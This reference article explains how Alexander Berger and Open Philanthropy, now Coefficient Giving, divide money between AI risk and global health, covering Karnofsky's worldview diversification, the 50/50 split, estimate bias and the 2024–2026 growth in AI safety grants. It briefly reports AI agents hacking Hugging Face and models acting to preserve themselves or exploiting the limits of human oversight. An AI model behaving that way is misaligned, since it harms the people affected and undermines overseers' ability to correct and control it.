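# Alexander Berger on dividing philanthropic money between AI risk and global health

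## Karnofsky's framework for dividing money between causes, 2016 to 2018

Alexander Berger is the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Berger studied philosophy and education policy at Stanford University, then became a research analyst at GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommended charities receive much of the funder's global health money. In 2011 Berger co-founded the project that grew into Coefficient Giving, according to the organisation's official biography, *Alexander Berger*. Berger was promoted to co-chief executive in 2021, in charge of giving for people and animals alive today, which Open Philanthropy renamed "Global Health and Wellbeing" at the same time. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, as Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*. Smith (2026)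 reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Berger came to research global public health, not AI, and was at first a bit sceptical of the interest in AI risk.

Most of the money belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple; Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. They give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff of its own. The funder began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By 2026 the couple had given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and other donors added over $200 million in 2025. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving passed $1 billion that year. The money goes to causes with little in common: malaria, lead poisoning,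 caged hens, housing policy and, since 2015, the safety of advanced AI.

The reasoning behind that spread comes from two long posts that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive who left in April 2024, wrote in December 2016 and January 2018. Berger later gave his own reasons, but these posts introduced the vocabulary and the first set of budgets.

### One measure, one cause

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why a foundation that used a single measure of good and funded whichever cause did the most good per dollar would send nearly all its money to one cause. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to change companies' egg purchasing spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that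 are 25% better, the campaigns buy the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. For someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity. For someone who values a person's year 100 times as much as a hen's, they still do 100 times as much good, and for someone who thinks chickens don't matter, they do none. The two causes would be roughly equal only if the right moral weight fell in one narrow range, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

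Karnofsky says these people differ in worldview, by which he means a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview involves empirical uncertainty about facts, such as what a campaign achieves, moral uncertainty about which moral view is right, such as how much animals or future people count, and methodological uncertainty about how to reason when the numbers are guesses. These are hard to separate in practice. A donor who gives nothing to AI safety may doubt the danger, care less about people not yet born, or distrust any calculation that includes a tiny probability.

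Karnofsky began with the argument for backing the best guess, which is strong. Expected value is the average good an action would do, weighting each outcome by its probability. A worldview that would be 10,000 times better than the rest if it were right is the best bet even with only a 1% chance of being right. Investors spread their money because ruin is especially bad for them, but a foundation that accomplishes nothing suffers no equivalent of bankruptcy. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk in this sense.

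*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a later forum essay, considers the case in which the good done is proportional to the money spent. A funder who maximises expected value then gives everything to the cause with the highest expected return, however small its lead. The essay arrives at a split only by changing the funder's goal, either to guarding against the worst case or to avoiding risk. Karnofsky had ruled out risk aversion as a reason to split the money, so he needed a different argument.

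### The arguments of 2016

Karnofsky's framework came from two premises. The first was that any of several worldviews might turn out to be the best guide after better thinking, since informed and reasonable people reject each of them. Karnofsky knew the objection that the far future should take priority even if the arguments for it are 99% likely to be wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky answered with cluster thinking, which means weighing many separate arguments and rules of thumb while limiting how much any one of them can count. On that basis Karnofsky judged the plausible worldviews to be "in the same ballpark of expected value", but admitted that this judgement was difficult to model formally.

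The second premise was that returns diminish, so each further dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the next decade or so, could fund the best opportunities, help the field grow and draw in other funders. Beyond that, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Cash transfers to the global poor were an exception, since each dollar does nearly as much good as the last even when the sums are vast.

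Karnofsky built a small example from these premises, with ten worldviews and enough money to give each one a standard grant. A standard grant does one unit of good in nine of them and five units in the tenth. Giving all the money to the tenth makes its grant ten times as large but only doubles the good it does, to 10 units. Dividing the money evenly produces five units from the tenth and nine from the others, for a total of 14. That is 40% more, even though one worldview is plainly the best.

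However, an even split is not the best one, and the example doesn't show how fast its conclusion weakens. The table extends the example with figures calculated for this reference, not taken from Karnofsky. They assume that the same curve holds at every scale, so that any tenfold increase in money doubles the good done.

| Value of the top worldview, relative to each of the other nine | All money to the top one | Even split | Best split | Top worldview's share in the best split |
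|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 units | 14 units | 15.7 units | 53% |
| 10 times | 20 units | 19 units | 24.5 units | 75% |
| 100 times | 200 units | 109 units | 201.7 units | 99% |

At five times the value, the top worldview should get about half the money. Above nine times, giving it all the money achieves more than dividing the money evenly. At a hundred times, diversifying properly adds less than 1% to what the funder would achieve by funding only the top worldview. Even that gain arises partly because the curve makes the first few dollars in any cause extraordinarily productive. Karnofsky said the argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, and that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

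He also thought that error in the estimates strengthened the case for splitting the money. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units per standard grant and another is worth nothing. The even split is certain to fund the 1,000-unit worldview and yields at least 1,008 units. Backing only the apparent favourite yields about 208 on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of being that worldview.

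The next argument treats worldviews as belonging to different people whose values no evidence would reconcile, rather than as rival guesses about a single truth. Before anyone knows who will be rich, these people might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will put some into each of the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The person who gets rich loses about half of what their own cause could have had, but the others gain far more than that. Karnofsky borrowed the phrase "veil of ignorance" for this, while noting that the set-up differs from the one the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for general readers, compares it to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree in advance to share the winnings. The argument needs no common scale of value, so a worldview that claims enormous stakes undermines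 it less than it undermines the expected-value argument. It doesn't settle who is included in the agreement or how large each share should be.

Option value is a more ordinary consideration. A funder with staff and contacts in many causes can expand quickly in any of them when its opinion changes. Three months earlier, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky had described changing his mind about AI risk. Working in many causes also makes the funder useful to donors whose best guesses differ from its own.

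The remaining benefits are practical. Grantmakers learn from one another's fields. Journalists puzzled by grants for AI safety can see what the funder cares about from its other work. Most long shots fail, so a funder that backs only one may never find out whether its judgement is any good. Backing ten different ones might produce a success or two to learn from. Karnofsky did not think any of this applied to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

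### The buckets of 2018

The 2016 post contained no method for setting the shares. Karnofsky proposed one in an update that Open Philanthropy published in January 2018. By then he had come to give more weight to longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future should largely guide what we do now. He put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually come to believe preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. He still had doubts, and his own intuitions leaned the other way. But a one-in-ten chance of a trillionfold difference makes the expected values very unequal, and on the curve in the table practically all the money would go to preventing extinction. Karnofsky accepted that using a single common measure would probably lead the funder to put everything into something close to longtermism, so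 to keep supporting several worldviews he had to question the common measure itself.

The argument goes through chickens again. Suppose a funder gives some credence to an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken counts for at least 1% of a person, and some to a human-centric view, on which it counts for nothing. There are two ways of combining them:

- Take a human life as the fixed unit. A 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view then gives a chicken an expected weight of at least 0.1% of a person. On the 2016 cost figures, that is enough to put the hen campaigns ten times ahead of malaria nets.
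- Take a chicken's life as the fixed unit. A person is then worth fewer than 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. A 10% credence in the human-centric view makes the expected worth of a person astronomical too, and the chickens get nothing.

Even when both calculations use the same credences, the choice of unit can reverse the answer. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them, and he concluded that the two views might have no common unit. A second difficulty was that some people favour the human-centric view because they distrust calculations built on guessed moral weights, so using such a calculation to settle their objection assumes that they are wrong.

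Karnofsky added his "outlier opportunities" principle, which says that a funder should take an opportunity to do a huge and unusual amount of good by one plausible worldview if it means giving up only a modest and ordinary amount by another. In his example, cage-free reforms do the equivalent of five human life-years of good per dollar, and GiveWell's top charities achieve one life-year per $500. A newly found treatment for a rare disease would improve two million life-years for $1 million, or two per dollar. That is a thousand times better than the usual human-focused grant but less than half as good as the reforms, so a funder with a single measure would turn it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. He suggested that this intuition might hold even if the arguments about units failed, though a committed maximiser can fairly answer that it begs the question.

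Karnofsky proposed dividing the money into buckets, each set aside for one worldview and spent by that worldview's standards. There would be a long-termist bucket and two near-termist ones, human-centric and animal-inclusive. Staff would compare each grant with the last dollar spent in the same bucket and would no longer hold all grants to one benchmark. The size of each bucket would depend on how credible the worldview seemed, how much would be at stake if it were right, and what bargains the worldviews might strike if they were separate people. In one such bargain, the long-termist bucket might grow if the risk of civilisational collapse rose above an agreed level and shrink if it fell below another. The funders of Good Ventures kept the final decision.

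Karnofsky expected the long-termist buckets to get at least 50% of available capital, most likely for work on global catastrophic risks, the funder's name for threats to civilisation such as advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that doesn't depend on exotic claims. For the time being, that meant following GiveWell's recommendations, which led to $75 million for its top charities for 2017.

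The 10% had a different basis from the rest. Karnofsky would have topped it up even if the buckets had produced less, though he admitted he had no fully satisfying explanation for this. He felt that under 1% would be clearly too little and over 50% clearly too much if other grants looked far better. One reason he gave was that costly and plainly well-meant giving shows others that a donor's values are sound. Karnofsky reported that the other members of the organisation's board of managers (Berger, Tuna, Moskovitz and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld) strongly shared the intuition but generally not that reason. He thought they would probably agree that without such giving they would worry more about deceiving themselves, given how ambitious the other work had become.

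### Objections to the buckets

Fixed budgets can leave every cause with less progress than the same money could have bought. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, imagined two causes with constant yearly budgets. The grants a funder makes and declines in one year imply an exchange rate between the causes, for example that a unit of progress in the first is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. The next year, the first cause has poorer opportunities and the second has richer ones, but the budgets don't change, so the implied rate falls outside that range. Both causes would have made more progress if the funder had moved money to the first cause in the first year and to the second cause in the next. Sempere preferred to estimate the relative value of causes directly, but acknowledged that such estimates are very rudimentary for work on the long-term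 future.

The bargains in the 2018 update were meant to capture gains of this kind, but Karnofsky had no settled procedure for them. A commenter in the forum discussion of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* explained why such a procedure is hard to write. Each bucket could borrow from its own future budgets, which removes much of the waste, but lending between buckets is riskier. If believers in AI risk grow more alarmed every year, they will borrow more every year from farm animal welfare and promise to repay when the alarm subsides, which may never happen. A separate bucket is meant to protect the other causes in case the AI worldview is badly wrong. For AI, that protection seems a better argument than the gains from trade, because a rate of exchange between AI safety and malaria nets would depend on the estimates in dispute, but it doesn't justify leaving budgets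 fixed out of habit.

Richard Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, accepted diversification but objected to the choice of worldviews. Chappell argued that the human-only near-termist bucket, which pays for most global health work, lacks a proper philosophical foundation, because concern for the near term ought to favour vast numbers of animals over poor people. Chappell saw a better case for global health in the fact that healthier people reliably make the world more capable, whereas calculations about long shots may be mistaken. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this criticism. In the 2018 update, Karnofsky wrote that no one could be highly confident that animals lack morally relevant consciousness, and based the human-centric view on distrust of guessed weights or on special obligations to people. Commenters soon objected that Chappell's alternative, a bucket devoted to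 building human capacity, might favour those best placed to contribute over those in extreme poverty.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, now puts the lack of a common scale first among its arguments and diminishing returns second. It grants that diminishing returns count for less when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. Coefficient Giving lists four worldviews, with scientific and technological progress now a separate one, and divides money among them mainly by how credible each seems overall. It calls the view that there is no common scale a controversial philosophical position, and accepts that a funder who divides money this way will fail to do the most good by any single standard.

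## Berger's 2021 case for not giving everything to AI risk

Berger gave his reasons for not giving everything to AI risk in July 2021, in an almost three-hour podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours published the full transcript as *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Wiblin told listeners that Open Philanthropy had been 80,000 Hours' largest funder for a few years. At the time, Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy's longtermist side, which in practice worked on AI, engineered pandemics and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

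Berger accepted much of longtermism. He was sympathetic to the idea that most moral value lies in the far future. He was dismissive of the claim that humanity can't last for millions of years, since other mammal species have. He also rejected the view that it is better in itself to help people sooner. But he doubted that the size of the future should decide what a funder does now, because people may be so bad at predicting and influencing distant events that even enormous stakes offer little guidance.

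Berger therefore attributed the disagreement mainly to how people reason under uncertainty, and much less to differences in values. He also thought it was a matter of degree, since he was happy to bet on expected value but wanted to stop sooner than a typical longtermist would. His main reason for funding global health was simply that children die for lack of cheap bed nets and a funder can prevent it. His doubts about how far to follow expected value explain why someone who takes longtermism seriously might still hold money back for global health.

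### Cluster thinking

Berger said cluster thinking was "the main thing going on in my mind". He took the idea from a 2014 post by Karnofsky, which contrasts it with sequence thinking. A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each step of one argument, multiplies the guesses and accepts the result. For AI risk, the guesses might be the number of people who could ever live, the chance that AI prevents their existence and the fraction of that chance a grant would remove. Berger noted that longtermists sometimes talk of humanity settling 10<sup>40</sup> stars. Including a number that large determines the result of any such calculation, even though, in Berger's words, "all that happened is somebody said something".

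Karnofsky's rule prevents this. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better. He supported the rule by pointing to forecasting systems, which do well by combining several models without letting any one dominate.

That evidence supports less than it seems to. In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, one reader pointed out that good forecasters average predictions, whereas Karnofsky's rule is about weighing decisions. A funder who averages the models and then maximises expected value is not protected from a single extreme estimate. Suppose an AI grant and a malaria grant are equally good according to nine models, but the AI grant is a million times better according to a tenth. On average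 the AI grant comes out about 100,000 times better, so the funder gives it all the money.

The limit on extreme arguments therefore needs its own justification, and Berger didn't have a formal one. When Wiblin said that nobody had managed to make diversification philosophically rigorous, Berger replied, "I just trust philosophy a little bit less". A committed longtermist can fairly object that Berger only stated the disagreement and didn't settle it.

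### Feedback

His next, more practical reason was that funders in some other causes can see whether their grants are working. Funders saw that early campaigns to free hens from cages worked, and the money going into them grew more than tenfold. Berger thought this accounted for a good part of what the farm animal movement had achieved in a decade. Mosquitoes develop resistance to the insecticide on bed nets, and a randomised trial can show that a newer net works 20% better. Funders can also learn from bad results. If the US prison population had grown after five years of grants for criminal justice reform, Open Philanthropy would have had to question the programme.

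Berger admitted that a single improvement of this kind rarely makes a tenfold difference, but said that the gains compound. For example, a programme that improves by 20% a year does about six times as much good per dollar after ten years. A funder who can't see results can't improve programmes this way, and Berger suspected that people underestimate this disadvantage.

Wiblin objected that some AI safety work gets quick feedback. Researchers who try to make an existing system follow instructions can see whether they have succeeded. Berger agreed, praised the work and said his colleague Ajeya Cotra hoped to fund more of it. But he said nobody can observe whether such work makes a catastrophe less likely. He saw the same problem in pandemic preparedness, where a funder can check whether hospitals use a new sequencing machine but not whether the machine has lowered the risk of extinction. He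 added that humanity is probably doomed anyway if it has to get AI right at the first attempt.

So feedback is as much a reason to prefer some AI grants to others as it is to prefer bed nets to AI. It has also become easier to see whether AI safety groups are useful. Smith reports that after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds.

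### Doubt about whether the work helps or harms

Berger thought longtermists paid too little attention to sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an action does good or harm. His example came from a friend, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, who had suggested that one of the biggest effects of the movement's worry about AI was to help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and so speed up AI progress. Berger said he had seen little discussion of this possibility, though he did not claim that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad.

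The astronomer Carl Sagan had made a similar argument about asteroids. He supported detecting them but opposed building technology to deflect them. He thought dangerous asteroids were so rare that someone would be more likely to use the technology as a threat than to save the Earth.

Doubt of this kind lowers a grant's expected value, but that value can remain large when the stakes are enormous. With a trillion lives at stake, a grant with a 50.001% chance of saving them and a 49.999% chance of losing them still saves a net 20 million lives on average. Berger doubted that anyone could know even that much about whether a grant helps or harms the distant future. Wiblin suggested assuming a 50% chance that the world is too chaotic to influence and a 50% chance that people who try to improve it tend to succeed. Trying loses nothing in the first case, he argued, so one should act as if the second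 were true. Berger called that assumption reasonable in ordinary life but "an extremely bad prior" for dangers that humans create, where an attempt to help can easily backfire.

The same doubt applies to malaria nets, which is a problem for Berger's argument. He cited a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman about someone who saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago. Most of the effect may have come from speeding up history very slightly, so that perhaps a hundred more people are alive today, which the rescuer couldn't have foreseen. Wiblin argued that a donor can't escape this doubt by going back to saving lives, because those lives also have unpredictable effects. Berger agreed. He called relying on everyday moral intuition good life advice but did not claim that it was philosophically true.

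Berger wanted longtermists to show that their projects beat ordinary good works over the long run. Climate change probably makes the future worse, but he said he didn't know whether preventing it helps the future more than saving a child in rural West Africa does, and that not knowing is a reason to hedge. The argument is strongest against vague projects, such as improving the judgement of governments. Nobody had shown him that better forecasting leads to peace, and he thought China might be more likely to invade Taiwan if it could predict the American response. He made an exception for AI risk. He did not think ordinary good works were better for the long-term future than work on AI risk, although he worried that some of that work might raise the risk.

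### Unspent money and side benefits

In 2021 Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it didn't know where to put the money, so a larger share for AI would mostly have gone unspent. Berger expected the longtermists to learn a lot about technology over the next decade or two, while opportunities in global health got slightly worse each year, so it made sense to spend faster on health. This was probably his most concrete argument for the split, but it depended on the state of the field at the time, and AI safety groups later ran short of money.

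He didn't extend the argument to careers. Global health already had large institutions that could absorb money and people, whereas longtermism was new and depended on effective altruists to staff it. Berger thought the world had too few longtermists and said he didn't want to talk anyone out of becoming one.

He also argued that work on global health helps the work on AI:

- **Experience.** Staff had learned how to fund policy advocacy in the United States, mostly from work outside longtermism.
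- **Contacts.** Open Philanthropy had funded Waitlist Zero, which campaigned to allow compensation for living kidney donors. During the pandemic its founder used some of the funder's money to start 1Day Sooner, which promoted trials that deliberately expose volunteers to COVID.
- **Appeal.** Berger expected an organisation split 50/50 between the two kinds of work to attract more staff and donors than one that worked only on AI risk.

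Wiblin doubted that lessons from animal welfare would help anyone make AI grants, and said a funder could learn more cheaply by reading the history of other people's philanthropy. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy did study that history, but that people learn more from colleagues and their own mistakes. He conceded that few lessons carry over except on tactics such as advocacy, where the longtermist staff were already using the same people and firms.

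The other objection was about honesty. Wiblin imagined a foundation whose staff all thought its health work was ineffective but funded it because it looked good. Berger agreed that such pure cynicism would be wrong, but said it did not describe him, because he cared about preventing deaths now and also wanted the long-term future to go well. He added that longtermists especially should accept indirect benefits, because they think almost everything a person does today matters mainly for its distant effects.

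The reply answers the charge of deception, but the side benefits justify only a modest share for global health. Berger thought returns within longtermism diminished so steeply that the last dollar might do orders of magnitude less good than the average one. Longtermists might therefore gladly give up the last 10% of their money for lessons that improved how they spent the rest. He estimated that a funder who cared only about the long-term future might put 10% or 20% into global health and wellbeing. His other arguments have to justify the rest of a 50% share.

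### The 50/50 split and the number of worldviews

When asked for a figure, Berger said about half for each side, with anything from 30% to 70% possible. In a later forum comment, Michael Townsend put the 2025 amount for global health and wellbeing at $400 million, which is a little under 40% of the total of just over $1 billion.

Berger said the split might change depending on which side found more good ways to spend money and how varied longtermism's causes were. If longtermism had ten unrelated causes instead of two concentrated bets on AI and pandemics, he would see less need to hedge, though he wasn't sure Karnofsky agreed. He wished Open Philanthropy had better principles for setting the shares, but said, "I really don't think we do at this point."

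Berger also had no principle for setting the number of worldviews. He preferred few, because a funder that creates a new one at every disagreement ends up copying the world's variety and loses its own perspective. Advocacy for economic growth, for example, could compete with GiveWell's top charities for the same money, because staff estimated that it might do about as much good per dollar. If the estimate had been a million times higher, Berger said, growth might have become a worldview with perhaps 20% of the portfolio, a figure he called "totally made up".

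On this account, a funder gives a cause its own bucket when a calculation in its favour would otherwise send it the whole budget. This limits the damage from a wild estimate, but it also keeps money in existing programmes when the estimate is correct. Berger admitted that the reasoning ended up in "some pretty post-hoc places".

Berger took a similar approach to donating a kidney, which he gave to a stranger in 2011. Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist, argued that giving about $5,000 to a GiveWell charity would do as much good, and said he would much rather do that. Berger didn't think Kaufman was wrong, but he denied that anyone has to choose between the two. In his view, a person can decide about the kidney and the money separately, without converting both into the same unit.

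### Animals as a test of consistency

A funder that keeps money for global health has to defend that choice against both AI and animal welfare. Chappell objects to the human-only bucket because AI has larger stakes and a dollar can relieve more suffering among farm animals. Chappell would replace the usual worldviews with three categories, which are relief of suffering, dependable growth in what humanity can do, and long shots with very large payoffs. Global health would count as dependable growth.

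Berger's 2021 arguments fit that list fairly well. He distrusted long shots and thought healthier, richer people were probably good for the future. But he said he wasn't confident of this, and Chappell's version depends on the long-run benefits being reliable. Berger's doubts about predicting the future therefore weaken the best available reason for helping poor people rather than hens.

In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023), Ariel Simnegar used Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' capacity for welfare to argue that cage-free campaigns do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. By that estimate, the campaigns would still be ten times better if pleasure and pain made up only 1% of what matters. Yet animals had received on average 17% of Open Philanthropy's neartermist funding. Open Philanthropy had given AI most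 of its longtermist funding in 2017, 2019 and 2021, even though many thoughtful people doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival. Simnegar asked why doubts about animals should count for more.

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for global health and wellbeing, replied that staff put the gap within a factor of ten. They gave animals less moral weight than Rethink Priorities did. They also thought the easiest campaigns were over and the next grant would therefore be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's figure. Oehlsen considered a factor of ten within the margin of error, given how uncertain the estimates were. Open Philanthropy hadn't decided whether to aim for its last dollar spent on animals to do as much good as its last dollar spent on people.

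A gap of that size is compatible with dividing the money, but it doesn't explain a share as low as 17%. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar's follow-up a year later, notes that most critics of the first essay still thought the next dollar would do more good if spent on animals. They included Shulman, who was not persuaded by Rethink Priorities' estimates but thought animal welfare was badly neglected.

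Berger's reasons for holding money back from AI also do little to help divide money within global health and wellbeing. Cage-free campaigns were his own leading example of useful feedback, and their results are easy to see. They differ from malaria nets mainly in the moral question of how much a hen counts. Berger's claim that the disagreement is about reasoning more than values therefore fits the choice between AI and global health better than it fits this one.

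### Inflated estimates

Near the end of the interview, Berger said that estimates made before a grant are probably too high, because programme officers want to make their grants and never write down a negative expected value. Almost five years later, writing for Coefficient Giving, he returned to the subject in a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, which titotal had posted on 11 February 2026. He linked to GiveWell's 2011 warning against taking such estimates literally, said the problem affected Coefficient Giving too, and called it "one reason among many" why he still found worldview diversification attractive.

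The post explains the "optimiser's curse", which inflates the winning estimate even when nobody is biased. Suppose that grants for bed nets and for AI safety are both really worth 10 units. The estimate for nets is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the estimate for AI safety is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. Each estimate is right on average. A funder who picks the higher one faces four equally likely cases:

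| Estimate for nets | Estimate for AI safety | Funder picks | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | Nets | 9 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | Nets | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 20 | AI safety | 20 | 10 |
| 11 | 20 | AI safety | 20 | 10 |

The winning estimate averages 15, although no option is worth more than 10. AI safety wins only when its estimate is twice what it should be. Adding options also makes the problem worse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect in 2006. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a typical error of one unit, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

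In titotal's simulation, a charity evaluator ranks 30 programmes whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 for the other, speculative half. A speculative programme ranks first 93% of the time. The evaluator would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative programmes, even though they are just as good on average. A comment on Chris Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) applies this worry to Berger's choice, since estimates are far less certain for the value of AI safety research than for the short-term benefits of cash transfers.

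The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior guess. If that guess is zero, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In the simulation, this correction multiplies ordinary estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. The correction alone doesn't justify diversifying, because a funder who maximises expected value will still back whichever cause has the highest corrected estimate. But it narrows the gaps between causes, so diminishing returns can move more money to the others. On the curve used to extend Karnofsky's example, cutting AI's apparent lead from 100 times to ten times would raise the share for everything else from 1% to 25%. *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying*, a forum question about this kind of argument, cautions that it wouldn't apply much when the gaps span many orders of magnitude.

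The size of the correction depends on how large the errors in the estimates are compared with the real differences in value between causes, and Berger and the longtermists already disagreed about those differences. If the true values of speculative programmes varied four times as widely as titotal assumed, their estimates would keep 80% of their value, the same share as estimates for ordinary programmes. Someone convinced that AI safety could really be worth vastly more than malaria nets will therefore discount it very little, and nobody has a record of true values to check that belief against.

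## How AI giving grew as Berger's expectations changed, 2024 to 2026

By March 2026 Berger had concluded that the people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted its progress much better than he had. In his letter that month, he wrote that he had always been glad colleagues worked on AI risk, but had at first doubted that the work was as important or as tractable as they believed. He had begun each of the last few years half-expecting progress to slow down, but it never did. Fast progress now looked to him like "the default path rather than an aberration".

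His evidence was mostly measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, a research group that tests AI, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. That length had grown from seconds to hours since 2020, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it. New models also reached benchmarks much sooner than most experts had predicted. Berger added in a footnote that bubbles also form when people extrapolate from recent trends.

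### The first shift of money towards AI

Funding had started to shift before Berger wrote the letter. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) described an internal review of how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks. The review began at the end of 2022.

Staff concluded that the case for funding work on catastrophic risks had grown stronger, partly because there was less money. The funder's available assets fell by about half during 2022 and then recovered half the loss, so it had to raise the standard a grant must meet. Most health grants do about as much good as the old standard required, whereas grants for catastrophic risks vary widely. If every health grant did between 0.9 and 1.2 times as much good as the old standard required, raising the standard by 30% would rule out all of them, but an AI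 grant that did ten times as much good as the old standard required would still pass easily.

Another large funder had also disappeared. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in late 2022. Open Philanthropy had expected it to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

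1 / (total funding in the field)

If expected funding falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good.

The last consideration was AI itself. AI risk had become a common topic in the news and governments were setting up safety institutes, but other philanthropists still gave little to work on it. Some of Berger's colleagues had expected AI breakthroughs like the recent ones. Berger said the continued advances had led him personally to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, and so to think it more important to avoid bad ones.

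Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants, and to cut its GiveWell donations to $100 million a year. Berger's change of mind only partly explains these decisions, since a smaller fortune and another funder's collapse also contributed. Berger told Smith that stock market listings by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If much of that goes to AI safety, the next dollar there will do less good, and the same logarithmic rule that favoured moving money into AI will favour moving some of it out.

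Open Philanthropy also renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023, because staff thought AI and pandemics could threaten many lives in the near future. A danger that may arrive within years threatens people alive today, so a funder can take it seriously without estimating how many people might live in the far future. This removes much of the disagreement of 2021, since Berger's distrust of such enormous numbers now gives him less reason to hold money back from AI.

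### Safety research that could be tested

In 2021 Berger's practical objections to a larger AI budget were that funders couldn't see results and that the longtermist team couldn't spend the money it had. Both objections weakened as models improved. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, pointed to early evidence of dangers that researchers had long predicted, such as models acting to preserve themselves or exploiting the limits of human oversight. Researchers could now test specific predictions on real systems and improve countermeasures that failed.

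By early 2025, according to Berger's letter, technical safety research had enough promising directions but was short of money and people. Open Philanthropy invited proposals and planned to award at least $40 million. Its technical safety funding rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. Karnofsky had guessed in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best AI opportunities for the next decade or so, but by 2025 Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants alone exceeded that amount.

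Some of the researchers came from programmes that Open Philanthropy had funded early. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Although the field can absorb $157 million, the last grants may have done less good than the first. The new tests also don't solve the problem Berger raised in 2021, that nobody can observe whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

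Berger also remained unsure whether such work helps or harms. In the review of 2024, he wondered whether safety advocates had contributed to a political backlash through "avoidable oversteps". He thought the first version of a California AI bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents of regulation.

### Hedging within the AI budget

Berger described "a diversified approach" to AI, in which Coefficient Giving spreads money across work that should help in many different futures rather than relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. This protects the funder if it misjudges how AI will develop, but not if AI never deserved so much money. Worldview diversification guards against that second mistake.

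Much of the uncertainty is about timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for short timelines and looks for projects that would be useful if those timelines prove correct. The other AI teams specialise by theme and hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update from the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking, describes most of their work as worth doing even if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

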